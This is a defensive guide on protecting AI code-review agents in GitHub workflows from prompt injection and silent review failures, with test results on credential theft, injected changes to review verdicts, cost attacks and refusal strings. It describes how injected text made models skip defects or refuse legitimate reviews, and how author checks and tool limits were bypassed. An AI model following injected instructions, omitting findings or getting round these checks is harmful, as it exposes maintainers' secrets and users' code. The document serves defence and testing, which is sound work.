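Separating the diagnosing agent from the agent with shell access fails if the first can send the second arbitrary text. A free-text field called "recommended action" could carry injected instructions to the second agent, and they would look more trustworthy because another agent appeared to have approved them. The summary form should have fields for a file, a line range and a category of fault, but none for commands or packages. Even then, injected text can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

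Before anyone follows a suggested fix, a source that the text's writer doesn't control should support it. For the crash, the agent could run the date conversion on a clean copy of the library, in an environment without secrets, and check whether it fails for 29 February. For the package, the maintainer could check whether the project already uses it or recommends it in its documentation. Asking the same service again wouldn't provide independent support. Fu and colleagues' server could repeat its advice at every retry, and in one experiment it changed its later responses according to what the agent had already done.

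An agent needs evidence for the proposed fix as well as for the fault. A stranger who finds a real bug can trigger a crash, then submit a report that describes it accurately but recommends a harmful package. The agent would reproduce the crash, but that wouldn't show whether the package is safe. A passing test can also miss a flaw in the fix. In the GitInject log case, the code that Claude wrote for the failing test had the same timing flaw as the token check in the changed-verdict experiment. A test that checks only whether the right token is accepted would pass despite that flaw.

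Sentry says its MCP service is designed mainly for coding agents with a human in the loop, and a person is well placed to make this last check. But a request to approve "install the package recommended by Sentry" would hide the most important fact, that a stranger could have written the recommendation. The maintainer needs to see the label showing this, the exact command, and any separate evidence the agent found for the recommendation.

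## Finding the ways a review can stop or miss a defect without anyone noticing

The precautions so far depend on the agent finishing its work and somebody reading the result. But a review agent can stop early, never start, or finish without mentioning a defect. In many set-ups, the pull request then looks much like one that got a clean review. Injected text can cause these silent failures, but so can an overloaded server or an exhausted budget.

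Maintainers on GitHub often judge a pull request by its checks, which are results that a workflow or an outside service reports for a particular commit. If a maintainer makes a check required, GitHub blocks the merge until it passes. A check that isn't required doesn't block the merge, even if it fails. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, success, skipped and neutral all count as passing. A required check can therefore pass without a completed review, and GitHub reports "success" for some jobs that never ran.

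The table shows how each failure appears when a project runs the agent in its own workflow.

| Failure | How the check appears | What else the maintainer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Passed, if the script looks only for errors | No comments, or a review that breaks off |
| The provider returns an error | Failed, unless the workflow ignores errors | An error message in the log |
| GitHub skips the whole workflow | Pending, if the check is required | No run and no comments |
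| GitHub skips only the review job | Passed | A skipped job and no comments |
| The budget or time runs out | Failed if the tool reports an error, passed if the script accepts a cut-off answer | An error message, or part of a review |
| The review omits a defect | Passed | An ordinary review |

According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the check from Anthropic's hosted reviewer always ends as neutral, even if the review failed or timed out. The check's title does change, for example to "Code review failed", but a neutral result passes, so a maintainer who looks only at whether GitHub allows the merge won't notice the failure. GitHub's Copilot normally leaves comments that neither approve nor block a change.

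### Refusals that arrive as successful responses

When a program sends a request to a model, the reply carries a status code, which is 200 for success and 400 or above for an error. Anthropic runs safety classifiers that can stop Claude's answer partway if they detect a possible policy violation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that the reply still has code 200, so monitoring based on error rates won't detect the refusal. The refusal appears only in a field called the stop reason, which records why the model stopped writing. If a project sends requests in batches, the results list a refused request as succeeded.

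Suppose the leap-year library's review script sends the volunteer's change to Claude, looks for an error, and extracts the findings from the reply. It fails the check if any finding is serious. If Claude refuses before writing anything, the script extracts an empty list and passes the check. If Claude refuses after writing two minor findings, the script posts them, and the maintainer sees what looks like a complete review.

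Checking the stop reason fixes this case but doesn't catch every refusal. Claude can also decline in a standard text response. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn can have the same stop reason as a finished one, so the script also has to check a second field.

According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes returns an empty reply without refusing. The reply carries the normal stop reason and typically follows a tool's output, which a review agent receives throughout its run. One of the document's sample functions returns an empty string in this situation. That would do little harm in a chat program, but in the library's script it would produce another empty list of findings.

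A safer script passes the check only if it has evidence of a completed review. For example, it could require an entry for every changed file, including files with no problems, and compare the entries with GitHub's list of changed files. A refusal, an empty reply or a cut-off answer would leave entries missing. This test can't show that the agent read each file carefully, but it stops the script from treating missing output as approval.

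### Resisting an attack can still lose the review

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from their census, with and without the hidden text, they also counted refusals.

| Model | No answer, with hidden text | No answer, hidden text removed | Pointed out the injection | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 of 43 | 1 of 43 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 of 43 | 4 of 43 | 24 | 0 |
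| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 43 | 6 of 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 43 | 0 of 43 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 resisted every attack but gave no answer to about half of them. A security test that counted only compliance with the injected instructions would give it a perfect score, even though the project would have lost 22 pieces of legitimate work. GPT-5.6 Terra neither complied nor refused, so a model can resist attacks without refusing work. Luna never refused either, but it was the only model that followed the attackers' instructions. A team that chose its model by how reliably it answers might therefore pick Luna.

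Opus also never pointed out an injection. In the 22 runs where it refused, the missing answer was the only sign that something was wrong, and in the other 21 there was no sign. Sonnet either refused or pointed out the injection in 40 of its 43 runs. A pipeline that ignores refusals as technical errors may therefore discard its only evidence of an attack.

Without the hidden text, Sonnet still refused four times and Opus six, apparently in reaction to the visible text. An honest report about leaked keys or a fix for a security hole may contain similar language, so refusals could be more common on security changes, where a missed review does the most damage.

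These rates don't predict how often a review agent will refuse, since only two of the attacks addressed a review agent. Some of the difference between the two conditions may also be due to chance, because there was only one answer per item.

A refused run also costs money. In the cost test by Isbarov and colleagues, it cost $0.32, compared with $1.11 when the model complied, and both runs used four minutes of GitHub's job time. Anthropic charges for the conversation that the Claude action sends to the model before the refusal, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says customers also pay for any output up to that point. Repeated refusals can therefore use up a budget that other contributors' reviews depend on. Isbarov and colleagues project $32 for a hundred refused runs, though they didn't test that many.

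### The Claude refusal test string

Anthropic published a test string, a fixed piece of text that once made Claude refuse. Developers could use it to check how their programs behaved when an answer stopped partway with no explanation, without having to write a request that broke Anthropic's rules.

Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* how this useful feature became a weakness. The string worked in any text that reached Claude, whoever had written it, so an agent that read it in a stranger's material would stop just as it would in a developer's test. Because the stranger didn't have to persuade the model of anything, the model's ability to resist injected instructions gave no protection.

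The stoppage could last longer if a program stored the conversation. Many programs resend the earlier conversation with each new request, so they sent the string again each time and Claude kept refusing. They recovered only when someone removed the string or cleared the history.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this behaviour as of May 2026, and Anthropic's current guidance on refusals no longer mentions a test string. Stored conversations are still a problem, because Anthropic warns that a program will get more refusals if it continues after one without resetting the conversation. An agent that uses one long conversation for several pull requests could therefore fail to review unrelated changes after a single refusal. Starting a new conversation for each pull request limits the damage to the one that triggered the refusal.

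### Provider errors

Anthropic lists server errors, overloads and timeouts among the messages that Claude Code users may see. These are easier to detect than refusals because the request itself fails, and the check fails too if the script lets the error end the job. But to avoid failed checks during outages, maintainers sometimes set the review step to continue after an error, and then the job can pass without a review.

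An outage can stop reviews on many projects at once. GitHub's *Copilot Code Review is degraded, and not returning responses to users* (2025) describes an outage on 15 December 2025 in which 46.97% of review requests failed over about three hours. A model-backed service that Copilot depends on had become slow, so requests timed out and a queue built up. Users saw a message telling them to request the review again, but anyone who didn't go back to the pull request would have been left without a review. Reviews failed again in June 2026, and GitHub's *Copilot Code Review Failing* (2026) told customers that they might need to repeat their requests.

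The provider's status page may be too slow to serve as an alarm. In the December outage, GitHub's first public notice came almost two and a half hours after the failures began. A project that counted its own missing reviews would have learned of the problem sooner.

### Skipped jobs

If a workflow starts but a condition skips the review job inside it, the job reports success. GitHub's *Status checks* confirms that such a job won't block a merge "even if it is a required check". GitHub does block the merge if the whole workflow is skipped by a filter that starts it only when certain files change, because the required check then stays pending.

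GitHub reports skipped jobs as successful so that they don't block unrelated pull requests. For example, a pull request that doesn't touch a project's website shouldn't wait forever for a job that tests only the website. But the same rule can defeat a security measure. Suppose the library's maintainers try to keep strangers' text away from the agent by running the review job only for trusted authors. If the review is a required check, GitHub will report success for pull requests from everyone else, even though the agent never read them.

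A review job can also be skipped because an earlier job failed. Suppose the review runs only after the tests pass, and the review is the only required check. When a test fails, GitHub skips the review and may still allow the merge. GitHub recommends adding the `always()` condition to a required job that depends on others, so that it runs whatever their outcome. The job must then check the earlier results itself, or it could pass despite a failed test.

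CircleCI, which also runs automated jobs for code projects, had planned to copy GitHub's rule and report skipped jobs as successes. Its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* says it chose instead not to report them at all, so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping the job. CircleCI's *GitHub App Integration* says the change is live. An auditor therefore can't assume that "skipped" means the same thing on two services, even when both report to the same pull request.

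Contributors can also skip GitHub workflows triggered by `push` or `pull_request` by including an instruction in the commit message. A required review check then stays pending and blocks the merge, but an optional review is skipped without a failed check to draw attention to it.

Sometimes the platform stops requesting reviews. When GitHub released its Code Quality product in July 2026, enabling it also made Copilot review every pull request to the project's default branch. Customers complained that this should be their choice, and on 7 August GitHub (2026) turned these automatic reviews off, including in projects that already had them. A team that had come to expect the reviews would have seen no error when they stopped. Copilot also didn't review very large pull requests, or automatically review those written by bots, until GitHub (2026) added both later that month. A project whose coding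 agent writes many of its changes could have had a large gap in its coverage.

### Budgets and time limits

A spent budget shows up differently depending on which program enforces it. In LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*, a developer ran Claude Code with a budget of one cent. It stopped with a clear error and exit code 1, which makes a workflow step fail, so the maintainer would see a failed check. The developer thinks Claude Code adds up the cost after each turn, so it could spend well over the limit before it stops.

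When an organisation reaches its monthly limit, Anthropic's hosted reviewer instead skips the review and posts one comment explaining why. The check is neutral, so the merge can go ahead. These limits are easy to reach on a busy project, since Anthropic says its hosted reviews cost an average of $15 to $25 each.

Copilot stops reviewing when the relevant budget runs out, and by default GitHub charges an automatic review to the pull request's author. Reviews of one contributor's pull requests can therefore stop while everyone else's continue, which makes the gap harder to notice. On 1 July 2026, some customers also remained blocked for up to 13 hours after their budgets reset, because GitHub's systems had saved the old "budget exhausted" status, according to GitHub's *Delays in copilot budget limits resets for some users* (2026).

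Length limits are more likely to go unnoticed. A model can reach the maximum length for an answer or fill its context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once. Claude reports both in the stop reason, but because the response still counts as successful, the script may post half a review as a whole one. If the agent works through the files in order, the later files get no comments, just as if they were fine. Anthropic recommends adding a note that the answer is incomplete, but a review script should also not mark the check as passed.

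Timeouts also differ in whether they block a merge. If GitHub stops a job that has run too long, the check ends as timed out or cancelled, and neither result satisfies a required check. If a review exceeds the separate time limit of Anthropic's hosted reviewer, the reviewer reports a neutral result, which does satisfy a required check.

### Completed reviews that leave something out

A review can run to the end, post its comments and still miss the defect. This happened in GitInject's changed-verdict experiment, where a contributor's instruction file made Claude overlook a flawed security check. None of the technical signals would have revealed the miss, because the model gave an answer, stopped normally and reported no error.

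Ordinary settings can have a similar effect. The library's instruction file has reviewers skip the calendar tables, so a wrong date there gets no comment and the check passes. Copilot doesn't review certain file types, including dependency files such as `package.json`. JavaScript packages declare their install commands in that file, so another reviewer would have to catch a pull request that added a command like the one in Cline's unauthorised release.

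Copilot may also review code less thoroughly than usual. It uses GitHub's workflow service to gather context from the rest of the repository, and if that service fails, Copilot still posts a review, but without the extra context. That review may miss a mistake that can be found only by comparing two files. The comments still arrive on time, so nobody has an obvious reason to ask for another review.

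A review can also be out of date. Copilot reviews a pull request only once unless the project has set it to review every push. If the volunteer gets a clean review and then pushes another commit, the old comments remain on the page even though Copilot has not reviewed the new code. With Anthropic's hosted service, new commits from a fork never trigger a review, so someone with write access has to request one each time.

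Required checks are stricter here because the latest commit must have a passing result before GitHub allows the merge. This helps only if the job reviews that commit, since a job that looks for any earlier review would pass again after every push. The script should record the ID of the commit the agent read and compare it with the one GitHub is about to merge.

Even a complete, current review can contain a mistake. Maintainers can only measure how often the agent misses defects by giving it some whose location they already know, for example in a test pull request.

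### Failing open, failing closed, or asking a person

When a review doesn't complete, a pipeline that fails open lets the change through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Anthropic's hosted reviewer fails open by design. Its documentation calls reviews "best-effort" and says that a failed one never blocks a pull request.

Failing open makes sense if a person reads every change carefully anyway. The project then loses only some extra comments during an outage, and urgent fixes can still go out. But people may come to rely on the agent. A maintainer who has seen it catch timing flaws for months may stop looking for them herself, and she won't start again on the day the review fails unless she knows it failed. When a review fails open, anyone who can stop the agent can also get a change past it.

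Failing closed prevents that, but it means any disruption can hold up work. In the December outage, a rule requiring a completed Copilot review would have blocked almost half of the affected requests until someone repeated them successfully. A security fix could have been among them. Maintainers who are often blocked for no good reason also tend to look for a way around the rule, and may override it without reading the change.

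When a project fails closed, how much disruption an attacker can cause depends on whether reviews share a budget. Injected text that makes the agent refuse to review one pull request delays only the attacker's own pull request. But if the attacker uses up a budget that all reviews share, failing closed blocks every contributor. A project that fails closed therefore needs separate limits for outside contributions.

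A third option is to send incomplete reviews to a person. The leap-year library could do this with a small final job, called a gate, that runs no matter what happened before it and is the project's only required review check. The gate passes if the agent has completed a review of the latest commit with no serious findings, or if a maintainer has approved that commit. Otherwise it fails and requests a maintainer's review. The gate's definition has to come from somewhere the contributor can't edit, such as the default branch, since they could otherwise rewrite the gate in the pull request it checks.

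With a hosted reviewer, the gate can read the result the service publishes. The result from Anthropic's reviewer includes a line with the number of findings at each severity level. The gate has to treat a missing line as an incomplete review. If it treats a missing number as zero, it repeats the mistake of the script that read an empty reply as a clean review.

Some failures don't need a person straight away. After a provider error, the workflow can wait and try again. After a refusal, the same model will usually refuse again, so Anthropic recommends sending the request to a different Claude model. This works for most programs, but in a review pipeline the text that caused the refusal may be an attack. Claude models differed in their resistance to GitInject's instruction-file attacks, and passing the text to a less resistant model could lead to a stolen credential or a false verdict instead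 of just a missing review. The second model should be at least as resistant as the first and run without access to secrets. If it also refuses, a person should take over.

A request for human approval should state that no automated review exists for the commit and give the reason, such as a refusal, an outage or a spent budget. If the request says only "approval needed", the maintainer may approve it without reading closely. She also needs the reason to decide how carefully to read. During an outage, many unrelated pull requests fail together, and most are probably harmless. If one pull request is refused twice while others go through normally, she should look at its raw text, including anything the web page hides, before opening it with her own agent.

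This takes less time than it may seem. Suppose the library receives ten pull requests a week, the reviews of two don't complete, and a maintainer needs 20 minutes to read each of those two. She spends 40 minutes a week, and some of those changes would have needed a careful reading anyway. She also has to read only the changes she wants to merge. If someone floods the project with pull requests that stop the agent, she can safely close them unread because the gate has already kept them out.

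The arrangement works badly for a project with hundreds of contributions a day and few maintainers. Such a project may have to fail closed and let contributors wait, or reserve human review for changes to sensitive code and accept the risk on the rest. Either way, the pull request should show that the agent's review is missing, so whoever merges it knows they are relying on their own reading.

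## Choosing triggers, permissions and filters

Injected text can steer a review that still finishes, and sending unfinished reviews to a person doesn't help in that case. To limit the damage, a maintainer has to decide who may start the agent, which secrets it can access during a run, which tools it has, which text to remove before it reads anything, and what its verdict may authorise. It makes sense to decide in that order, because each later decision limits the harm if an earlier one fails.

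Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these settings with GitInject. For each defence, they ran the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request five times each. They also ran five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting out-of-date documentation, to see how much each defence impaired normal reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Legitimate tasks completed | Which attacks remained |
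|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All |
| Checkout credentials not stored | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four changed verdicts, theft of the Gemini key, the cost attack |
| Tools restricted | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four changed verdicts, the cost attack |
| Markdown files removed | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Both attacks in the description, the cost attack |
| Outside authors refused | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None |
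| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All, but the agent can't merge |
| Credentials, tools and Markdown defences together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | A changed verdict through the description, the cost attack |
| Those three, with outside authors refused | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None |

Four of the nine attacks steal a credential, four change the verdict, and one increases the model bill. In each group of four, three attacks use an instruction file and one uses the pull request's description. Each attack ran on a workflow and model where it already worked, so the 9 of 9 in the top row is a baseline and doesn't measure how vulnerable agents are in general.

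### Who may start the agent

Refusing authors outside the trusted list stopped all nine attacks, the best score in the table, but every attack came from such an author, so the filter could hardly have failed. It would not stop a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged, or an attack from a trusted contributor's stolen account.

Nine attacks is also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 30%, by the statistical method Isbarov and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper.

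The table omits two further attacks because they arrive through issues, which none of these defences covers. In one, a workflow let anyone start Cline's agent by mentioning it in an issue comment, and the agent then posted a list of the owner's private repositories. Restricting the trigger to the project's owner and members would have kept outsiders from starting the agent.

This filter hinders legitimate work more than its score of 4 out of 5 on legitimate tasks suggests. Four tasks still ran, presumably because their authors were on the trusted list. The volunteer in the leap-year library isn't on that list, so she would get no automated review.

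The filter also has to recognise trusted authors correctly. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that the author check in Anthropic's Claude action, which is supposed to require write access, accepted any GitHub App (a kind of automated account) until January 2026, whatever its permissions.

This exception was based on the assumption that an administrator had chosen to install the App. But anyone can create an App, and an App can open an issue or pull request on any public repository, even if nobody has installed it there. A stranger could therefore submit the text through an App, and the check would treat the App as trusted.

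The gap affected the mode that runs a prompt set in the workflow. In the other mode, which responds when someone mentions Claude, the action also checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a person. Anthropic's repository for the action had a vulnerable workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it.

RyotaK reported the problem on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human account in both modes. Apps can no longer start the action by default. A project that makes an exception for its own bots should name each one, since allowing all bots would bring the problem back.

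An author check can also fail because text on GitHub can change after the check passes. RyotaK found that someone with permission to edit issues could wait for a trusted user to open one, then change it before Claude read it. An outsider could get that permission by stealing a token from the issue-sorting workflow in Anthropic's published examples, which anyone could trigger. In response, Anthropic changed the action to ignore issues and comments edited after the run starts.

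CodeAnt AI found that this protection later had a gap. When a label started version 1.0.185 of the action, the action checked the permissions of the account that had triggered the run, but took the cut-off time from the newest event with the same label, which another account might have created. An auditor therefore needs to confirm that the permission check covers the exact version of the text that the agent will read.

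After reporting around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, RyotaK recommends against letting users without write access trigger workflows, even those with few permissions. A project that needs to let them do so anyway has to rely on the remaining four decisions.

### Which secrets the run can reach

GitHub's standard checkout step normally saves the repository token on the runner's disk so later steps can use it. Setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents this. It was the only defence in the table that caused no legitimate tasks to fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the checkout step, whether or not it runs an agent.

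The setting blocked three of the four thefts. The fourth took the key used to bill Gemini usage, which the checkout step never handles. Google's program keeps that key in its own memory and withholds it from the commands the agent starts, but in the test a command recovered the key from the program that had started the command. Anthropic now also withholds secrets from the commands Claude starts. The Gemini result suggests this helps only if the agent can't inspect other programs on the same machine.

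The setting has no effect on changed verdicts or on the cost attack, because neither requires a stolen credential.

Some runs start without a powerful secret but can request one. The default Claude workflow lists read-only access to the code, but its `id-token: write` permission lets it prove its identity to Anthropic's server and receive a token that can change the code. RyotaK showed that someone who stole the credentials for that request could get the same token. The last column of the library's table of text fields should therefore list what a run can obtain as well as what it starts with.

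Nakibly and Babo advise keeping repository secrets and cloud credentials out of any job that an outsider's issue or comment can start. An agent that labels issues needs to read them and add labels, but it does not need a token that can push code. For the library's triage agent, this also means no longer sharing a cache with the nightly publishing job.

The key for the model is harder to remove, because the agent can't run without it. The library could give its agents a separate key with a low spending limit. A thief would then gain little, and the maintainers could cancel the key without stopping anything else.

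### Which tools the agent has

Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts, including the theft of the Gemini key, because each one depended on a shell command. It also blocked the one legitimate task that needed a shell. The four verdicts still changed because the reviewer only had to leave out a finding. The cost attack still worked because the project pays for the model to read and write text whether or not it can run commands.

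Restrictions need to cover even commands that look harmless. The Gemini workflow in the test limited the agent to a few commands for reading and printing text, but the thefts still succeeded. Microsoft warned of a similar weakness in Claude Code's file-reading tool, which injected text might steer toward sensitive files on the runner.

RyotaK found that an agent could leak a secret through GitHub's command for viewing issues. The command accepted a web address where it normally takes an issue number, so the agent could send the secret to another server by putting it in the address. Anthropic replaced the command with a version that accepts only a number. A list of permitted tool names would not have prevented this, because the danger was in what the agent passed to the tool.

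Restricting commands also doesn't stop the agent from writing a malicious file that another job runs later. Isbarov and colleagues list this as a remaining risk. A maintainer can reduce it by not giving write access to agents that only review code.

### CapScope and permissions for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system that uses permissions fixed in advance to decide whether a tool call may go ahead, without judging whether any text is malicious.

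Before the agent opens a file, a separate call to a language model predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. Ordinary code then turns the prediction into a fixed list of permissions, called capabilities. The list is stored outside the conversation, so nothing the agent reads later can add to it.

Each capability combines a type of effect *e* (reading, writing or running a command) with a test φ, such as whether a file is inside a certain folder. A tool call with details *a* goes ahead only if the agent making it holds a capability of the right type for which φ(*a*) is true. When one agent delegates work to another, it can pass on a capability with a new test φ′ only if

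φ′(*a*) ⇒ φ(*a*) for every *a*

In other words, anything the new test permits must already have been permitted by the original list.

In the leap-year library, one agent could run the failing test while another edited the date function. If the test's output contained an injected instruction to change a source file, the agent running the test would not have permission to do so. A single set of permissions for the whole task would have to allow such edits, because the repair itself requires changing a source file.

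Bouras and colleagues tested the idea on five small Python projects with one bug each. They put injected text in a README, an instruction file, a file describing a skill, a code comment or the test output. The text was an instruction to do something plausible that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's own scripts. They tested four arrangements and tried each combination of project, location and arrangement three times, for 300 runs.

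| Arrangement | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of banned actions made almost no difference, because it covered familiar dangers and the injected instructions were for ordinary project work. With CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 of 75 runs, but the permission check stopped nearly all of those attempts.

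All three attacks that got through used AGENTS.md, which the coordinating agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that a permission can be broader than its task requires, or that injected text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a task and therefore which permissions it hands over. The frozen list still limits the damage, but an attacker can misuse any permission on it.

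CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because agents kept retrying after a refusal. The median was 208 seconds, and five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the average. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the first prediction had left out permission for the necessary edits. A person could have approved those edits, but the test didn't allow human approval.

The evidence for CapScope is promising but comes from one model and five small repairs. CapScope needs a sandbox, since an agent with permission to run the tests can run whatever code those tests contain. It also doesn't keep data secret, because an agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy data from the first to the second.

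The test didn't cover two problems that arise in a review pipeline. CapScope's first model call reads file names, and contributors choose the names of new files. More importantly, a review agent needs permission to post reviews, so CapScope would let it post a misleading one.

### Which text to remove

Removing every Markdown file from the checkout stopped the six attacks that used instruction files, because the agent had no instruction files to load. The two attacks in the pull request's description and the cost attack still worked, because their text was never in a file.

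Combining this with the credential and tool defences left only two attacks working, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend the combination for projects that want fully automated review of outside contributions. With it, the agent completed four of the five legitimate tasks, as it did with tool restriction or Markdown removal alone, so those two defences probably prevent the same task.

The first remaining attack uses the description to argue for approval, and none of the three defences covers the description. The second is the cost attack. GitHub allows descriptions of up to 65,536 characters. A workflow can't lower that limit, but it can check the length before starting the model and reject anything too long. This would also reject some large, legitimate contributions.

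Adding the author filter to the combination brings the attacks to zero but loses one more legitimate task. Going by the table alone, a team willing to refuse outsiders would do better with only the author filter, which also reaches zero and keeps more tasks. RyotaK's finding is a good reason to keep the other defences anyway, because they determine what a stranger's text can do if the author check wrongly admits the stranger.

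Removing hidden text is another option. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from their census with the HTML comments removed, no model followed any of them. With the comments left in, only GPT-5.6 Luna had followed any. Every attack in the census was in an HTML comment, so the replay did not test attacks in visible text, such as the pull-request title that Guan used.

Removing all hidden text also removes the notices, settings and coordination markers that projects rely on, and these far outnumber the attacks. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering hidden text by author, removing what outsiders write and keeping what the project's members and bots write.

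Data on 43 attacks suggest that filtering by author would work well. Repository owners posted 13 of the attacks, including 11 bait issues meant for other people's agents. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project they targeted, and one came from an account that no longer exists. An author filter would have removed at least 29 of those 30 without blocking the projects' own messages.

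A filter that checks only the author would treat a notice from the project's template as text hidden by the contributor. This is usually harmless because most such notices are meant for the contributor's agent, which has already read them. If a template contains settings for the project's own reviewer, the maintainers can move them to the trusted instruction file. They can also compare hidden text with the template, as in the census, and investigate anything that doesn't match.

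GitHub uses both methods for its Copilot cloud agent, which writes code and opens pull requests. It withholds all comments written by users without write access, and it removes HTML comments from the text it passes to the agent. Guan's attack on Copilot depended on hidden text reaching the agent, so the filter was either added later or didn't cover that route. A filter in the workflow can also be bypassed if the agent can fetch the original text with its own tools, so the same filter needs to cover tool output.

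### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

An older defence leaves the text in place and marks it as untrusted. Hines and colleagues described one version, spotlighting, in 2024, and Microsoft later used it in parts of its Azure DevOps server. Marking adds little overhead and keeps information that a filter would remove. However, it works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted every time, whereas CapScope can block an action even after injected text has led the model to attempt it.

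Bouras and colleagues point out that defences inside the model remain probabilistic. For example, the general warning that Fu and colleagues tested barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marking is also a poor fit for instruction files, because the agent would have to distrust a file it has been told to follow. Isbarov and colleagues cite a large public competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026, as evidence that models can't yet do this reliably.

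Newer models do much better on some tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that scans tool output and warns Claude about anything that looks like an injection. This is a selective form of marking. A separate classifier also checks Claude's actions before they run. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each with this system on, and none of the 720 attempts worked on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

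This is weak evidence for marking, though, because the models resisted almost every attack even with the system off. The average success rate was only 0.09%, which left little for the warnings to improve. The attacks were also designed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer ones. A project can reasonably add marks to its prompts, but it shouldn't give an agent a secret or a tool on the assumption that the marks will work.

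### What the verdict may authorise

Under advisory-only permissions, the agent can comment on a pull request but can't merge it. All nine attacks still worked, because a leaked token, a missed flaw or a large bill does its damage before anyone merges anything. The test didn't measure this defence's main benefit, which is that a false verdict can't put bad code into the project unless a person merges it.

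In the attack on a documentation project's fork that Microsoft reported in June, injected text led the agent to propose adding an invisible element to a web page. If the change had been merged, the published page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. With automatic merging, nobody would have had a chance to notice the element beforehand.

Nakibly and Babo advise that a model's verdict alone should never be enough to pass a security gate, because an attacker can influence it. The same applies to the approval markers that some projects' agents leave for each other, which are easy to copy.

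Letting an agent block a change is safer than letting it approve one, because a false objection takes some of a maintainer's time but a false approval can release a vulnerability to everyone who uses the library. The library's agent could therefore hold up a merge by reporting a serious problem, but a clean review shouldn't replace a maintainer's approval or let a change skip its tests.

GitHub applies similar limits to the Copilot cloud agent. The agent can push to only one branch, and it can't approve or merge a pull request. By default, workflows don't run on its changes until someone with write access has reviewed the code. The person who asked Copilot for a change can't approve it, which prevents a developer from using the agent to get around a rule that requires a second person's approval.

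### What human approval can prevent

Requiring a maintainer to approve an outside contributor's run stops an attack only if the maintainer refuses. An approved run still needs the same limits on secrets, tools and merging.

A trusted user's approval can give an attacker the access they lack. Tenable (2026) found that an outsider could exploit the Claude action's `.mcp.json` flaw when a trusted user started the action on the outsider's pull request, for example by commenting. The outsider's program then had access to all the workflow's secrets. The author check had worked correctly, because the person who started the run was trusted. Tenable lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version, but the public advisory lists 1.0.74, so 1.0.78 is the safer minimum.

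Some agents instead ask for approval before running each command, as the one on the maintainer's laptop might. Anthropic studied how well this protects people by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

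The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but together with the experiment it suggests that many people approve out of habit.

Adding a human check to an automatic one helps little if the person has stopped reading. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%).

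Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial project where a mistake had no consequences for them, and a maintainer protecting her own library might be more careful. The experiment also tested requests to run a single command, which is a different task from reading a contribution before its workflow starts.

The same article has some evidence that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections probably reflect disagreement about the work rather than concern about safety, but they show that people do read the plans.

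The library's maintainer will therefore probably do better with one approval per outside pull request than with dozens of approval requests during the run. The approval page should show the raw description, any changed instruction files and the secrets the run will receive. If the contributor changes the text or the code afterward, the approval should lapse. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how often she would notice injected text on such a page, so the run should still have only the access the review needs.

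## Testing the pipeline before relying on it

A workflow file can look safe and still let an attack through, and some attacks that look possible fail for reasons nobody planned. Isbarov and colleagues found a way to steal a repository token only after three simpler attempts failed because of the runner's sandbox and network limits. A maintainer can find out which attacks work on her own pipeline only by running it. It is safest to first fix whatever she can find without running anything, then test on a copy that contains nothing worth stealing.

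### What static checks can find

A static check examines files without running them. It works well for mistakes visible in the text, such as a workflow that pastes a stranger's words into a prompt. Aikido's free scanning rules look for this mistake. GitHub's engine, CodeQL, uses fixed rules to find security problems in program code. The release note for CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) describes a rule for JavaScript and TypeScript that looks for injection into a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model.

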